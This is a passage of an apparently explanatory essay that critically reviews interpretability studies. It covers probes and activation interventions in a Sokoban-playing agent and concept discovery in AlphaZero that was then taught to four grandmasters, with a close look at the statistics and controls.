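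McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) discuss both problems in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Testing the probe on new positions does not solve them, because the same coincidences will usually occur there too. They suggest changing the activations that the probe reads and checking the effect on the rest of the network, but warn that this could put the network in a state it would never reach in normal play, as blurring a screen can.

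Bush and colleagues carried out such an intervention. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the square's activations:

g′ = g + w_k

In one set of levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. In another set, they did the same with two routes for pushing a box. Each set had 25 original levels, which they rotated and reflected to make 200. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

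| Type of level | Layer | Probe weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths for the agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Two paths for the agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Two paths for the agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Two routes for a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Two routes for a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Two routes for a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often. In the levels where the agent had two paths, their success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets of weights, so some sets must have sent the agent the long way quite often. This suggests that disturbing the short path is sometimes enough to redirect the agent. The last row is the most convincing result because random weights almost never worked there, while the probe's weights usually did.

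Another experiment is harder to explain as disturbance, because disturbing an agent is unlikely to make it play better. In 200 further levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target would have blocked the way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time to calculate. When Bush and colleagues added weights that represented the right moves, the agent could solve levels without the extra time. The results depended on the layer, and in layer 2 the weights for box directions alone did no better than random ones.

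These interventions show that the information behind the arrows influences the agent's route. But Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes mainly from looking at arrows. In some levels, the arrows adapted when walls appeared or disappeared during play, but the researchers report examples of this rather than a measured success rate.

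They also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network, and preliminary probe results from a simplified Pac-Man game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) is a later attempt to describe how a recurrent network plans when playing Sokoban.

### A world champion reviews AlphaZero

An earlier project combined probes with an expert's opinion to study AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

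In the published version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues (2022) probed the network for parts of the formula that the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and for 116 concepts they programmed themselves. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games. Their controls included probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels. The probes could predict many concepts only after about 32,000 of the network's million training steps.

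McGrath and colleagues also tested how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position. The value of the pieces mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later. A probe could decode imbalance, a Stockfish concept, from early layers of the network, but imbalance contributed almost nothing to predicting the evaluation, which illustrates the danger of relying on probes. This analysis is only correlational, though, because they did not alter the activations.

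Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved at four stages of training. He wrote his assessment before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued pieces crudely and the version from step 32,000 valued them soundly. He found the next version better at king safety, and the last better at judging which attacks would succeed.

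This matches the order found in the statistical analysis, and the agreement is stronger evidence because Kramnik had not seen that analysis. His assessment is still one person's opinion, and nobody scored it. Strong players often discuss weaker play in terms of lost pieces and exposed kings, so some agreement was likely whatever the network had learned. He also judged how the versions played, so his assessment cannot confirm that a probe had found the part of the network responsible.

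### Extracting chess concepts that people may not know

Probes like these can find only concepts that a researcher has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero might have and people might not, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that a list of weights, v, can represent it. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of a preferred and an inferior sequence, the weights have to satisfy:

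v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Among the weights that satisfy this, the method picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of them at zero. (The published formula would allow every weight to be zero, so the program presumably also requires some minimum difference.) Suppose a network had two activations, with values of 4 and 1 in the preferred sequence and 1 and 3 in the inferior one. Weights of 1 and 0 could represent a concept that favours the preferred sequence, because they give it a score of 4 and the inferior one a score of 1. Weights of 0 and 1 could not, because they give the preferred sequence a score of only 1 and the inferior one a score of 3.

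For some concepts the inequality is reversed, because a plan can also be good because it avoids something. The same weights must then work in other positions, which become the concept's examples.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

*Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's examples should improve its play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

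The novelty test measured how accurately each concept's weights could be reconstructed from patterns in the network's activations, once using human games and once using AlphaZero's own games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages.

The student in the teachability test stands in for a human reader, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what it can learn may differ from what people can. The novelty test shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of the human games in the sample, but a grandmaster might know the idea and rarely have a chance to use it.

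How far AlphaZero relies on the concepts is also uncertain. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues (2023) shifted the network's activations towards a concept, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was larger for concepts whose weights had done better on test positions. But they report this for established strategic themes, not for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters. The evidence for the new concepts is that their weights separate preferred from inferior sequences and that the examples help another network to play like AlphaZero.

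### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved one set without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

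| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, they got 25% of the puzzles right before the teaching and 47% after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

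Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 correct answers, so the standard error cannot be much below 0.32. The gain could still be significant with that figure, but the calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four players. One player accounts for five of the 11 extra answers. All four players improved, which would happen about one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time.

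Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. The two tests used different puzzles, which Schut and colleagues allocated at random, but 12 puzzles are too few to guarantee equal difficulty. The players had also just seen a dozen or more examples of how AlphaZero plays, and may have learned to look for strange, quiet moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible because they already search for such moves.

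The study had no human control group, although its experiment with the student network did include a comparison with random positions. A similar comparison for the players would not have required more grandmasters. Each player studied a different set of concepts, so the final test could have included puzzles on concepts that only the other players had studied. If players had improved equally on those puzzles, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style, or about the test, rather than the particular concepts.

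### What the players' comments add

The players also wrote comments, calling ideas "clever" and "very nice" and describing some moves as "something new" or "not natural". To protect the players' anonymity, Schut and colleagues do not say who wrote each comment, so most comments cannot be matched to the scores in the table.

The longer comments are more informative. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. After seeing this, the grandmaster agreed that the move was "clever as it provokes h6". This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

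The player and the researchers also interpret the move differently. Schut and colleagues think the novel element is a queen sacrifice that the pawn advance makes possible several moves later. In the published comment, the player does not mention the sacrifice and explains that the advance weakens one of Black's plans and gives White's own pawns something to attack. Both may be good reasons for the move, but a score that counts only the first move cannot show which idea the player learned, or whether the weights represent either one.

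Players' comments can also help explain wrong answers. Before the teaching, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan. In a final test puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player had not learned the concept. They also report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose a different one, and they attribute this to overthinking. These players may have learned more than their scores suggest, or they may only have been considering more unusual moves.

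### When a few experts can replace a larger study

A small panel makes sense when few people could understand the explanation. Most chess players would learn little from a position that puzzles a grandmaster, and their failure would not show whether the concept is sound. Experts can also expose a bad explanation without any statistics. If all four players had pointed out that AlphaZero's continuations lost a piece, or that the supposedly new ideas appeared in standard textbooks, their objections would have cast serious doubt on the project's findings.

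Favourable comments are less decisive. People who spend hours on puzzles from a famous chess program may be inclined to find its moves profound. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew the system well, having co-authored the earlier AlphaZero paper. Praise for a move is also not evidence that the puzzles grouped under one concept share an idea. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element may not be immediately clear, and they wrote the published descriptions of the concepts themselves.

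The grandmasters could have tested this directly by sorting unlabelled puzzles into groups. If their groups had matched those from AlphaZero's activations more often than chance, that would have been evidence that the concepts mean something to people. With dozens of puzzles per player, even four experts could have given a reasonably clear answer for these concepts. The result would not show how well other players could learn them.
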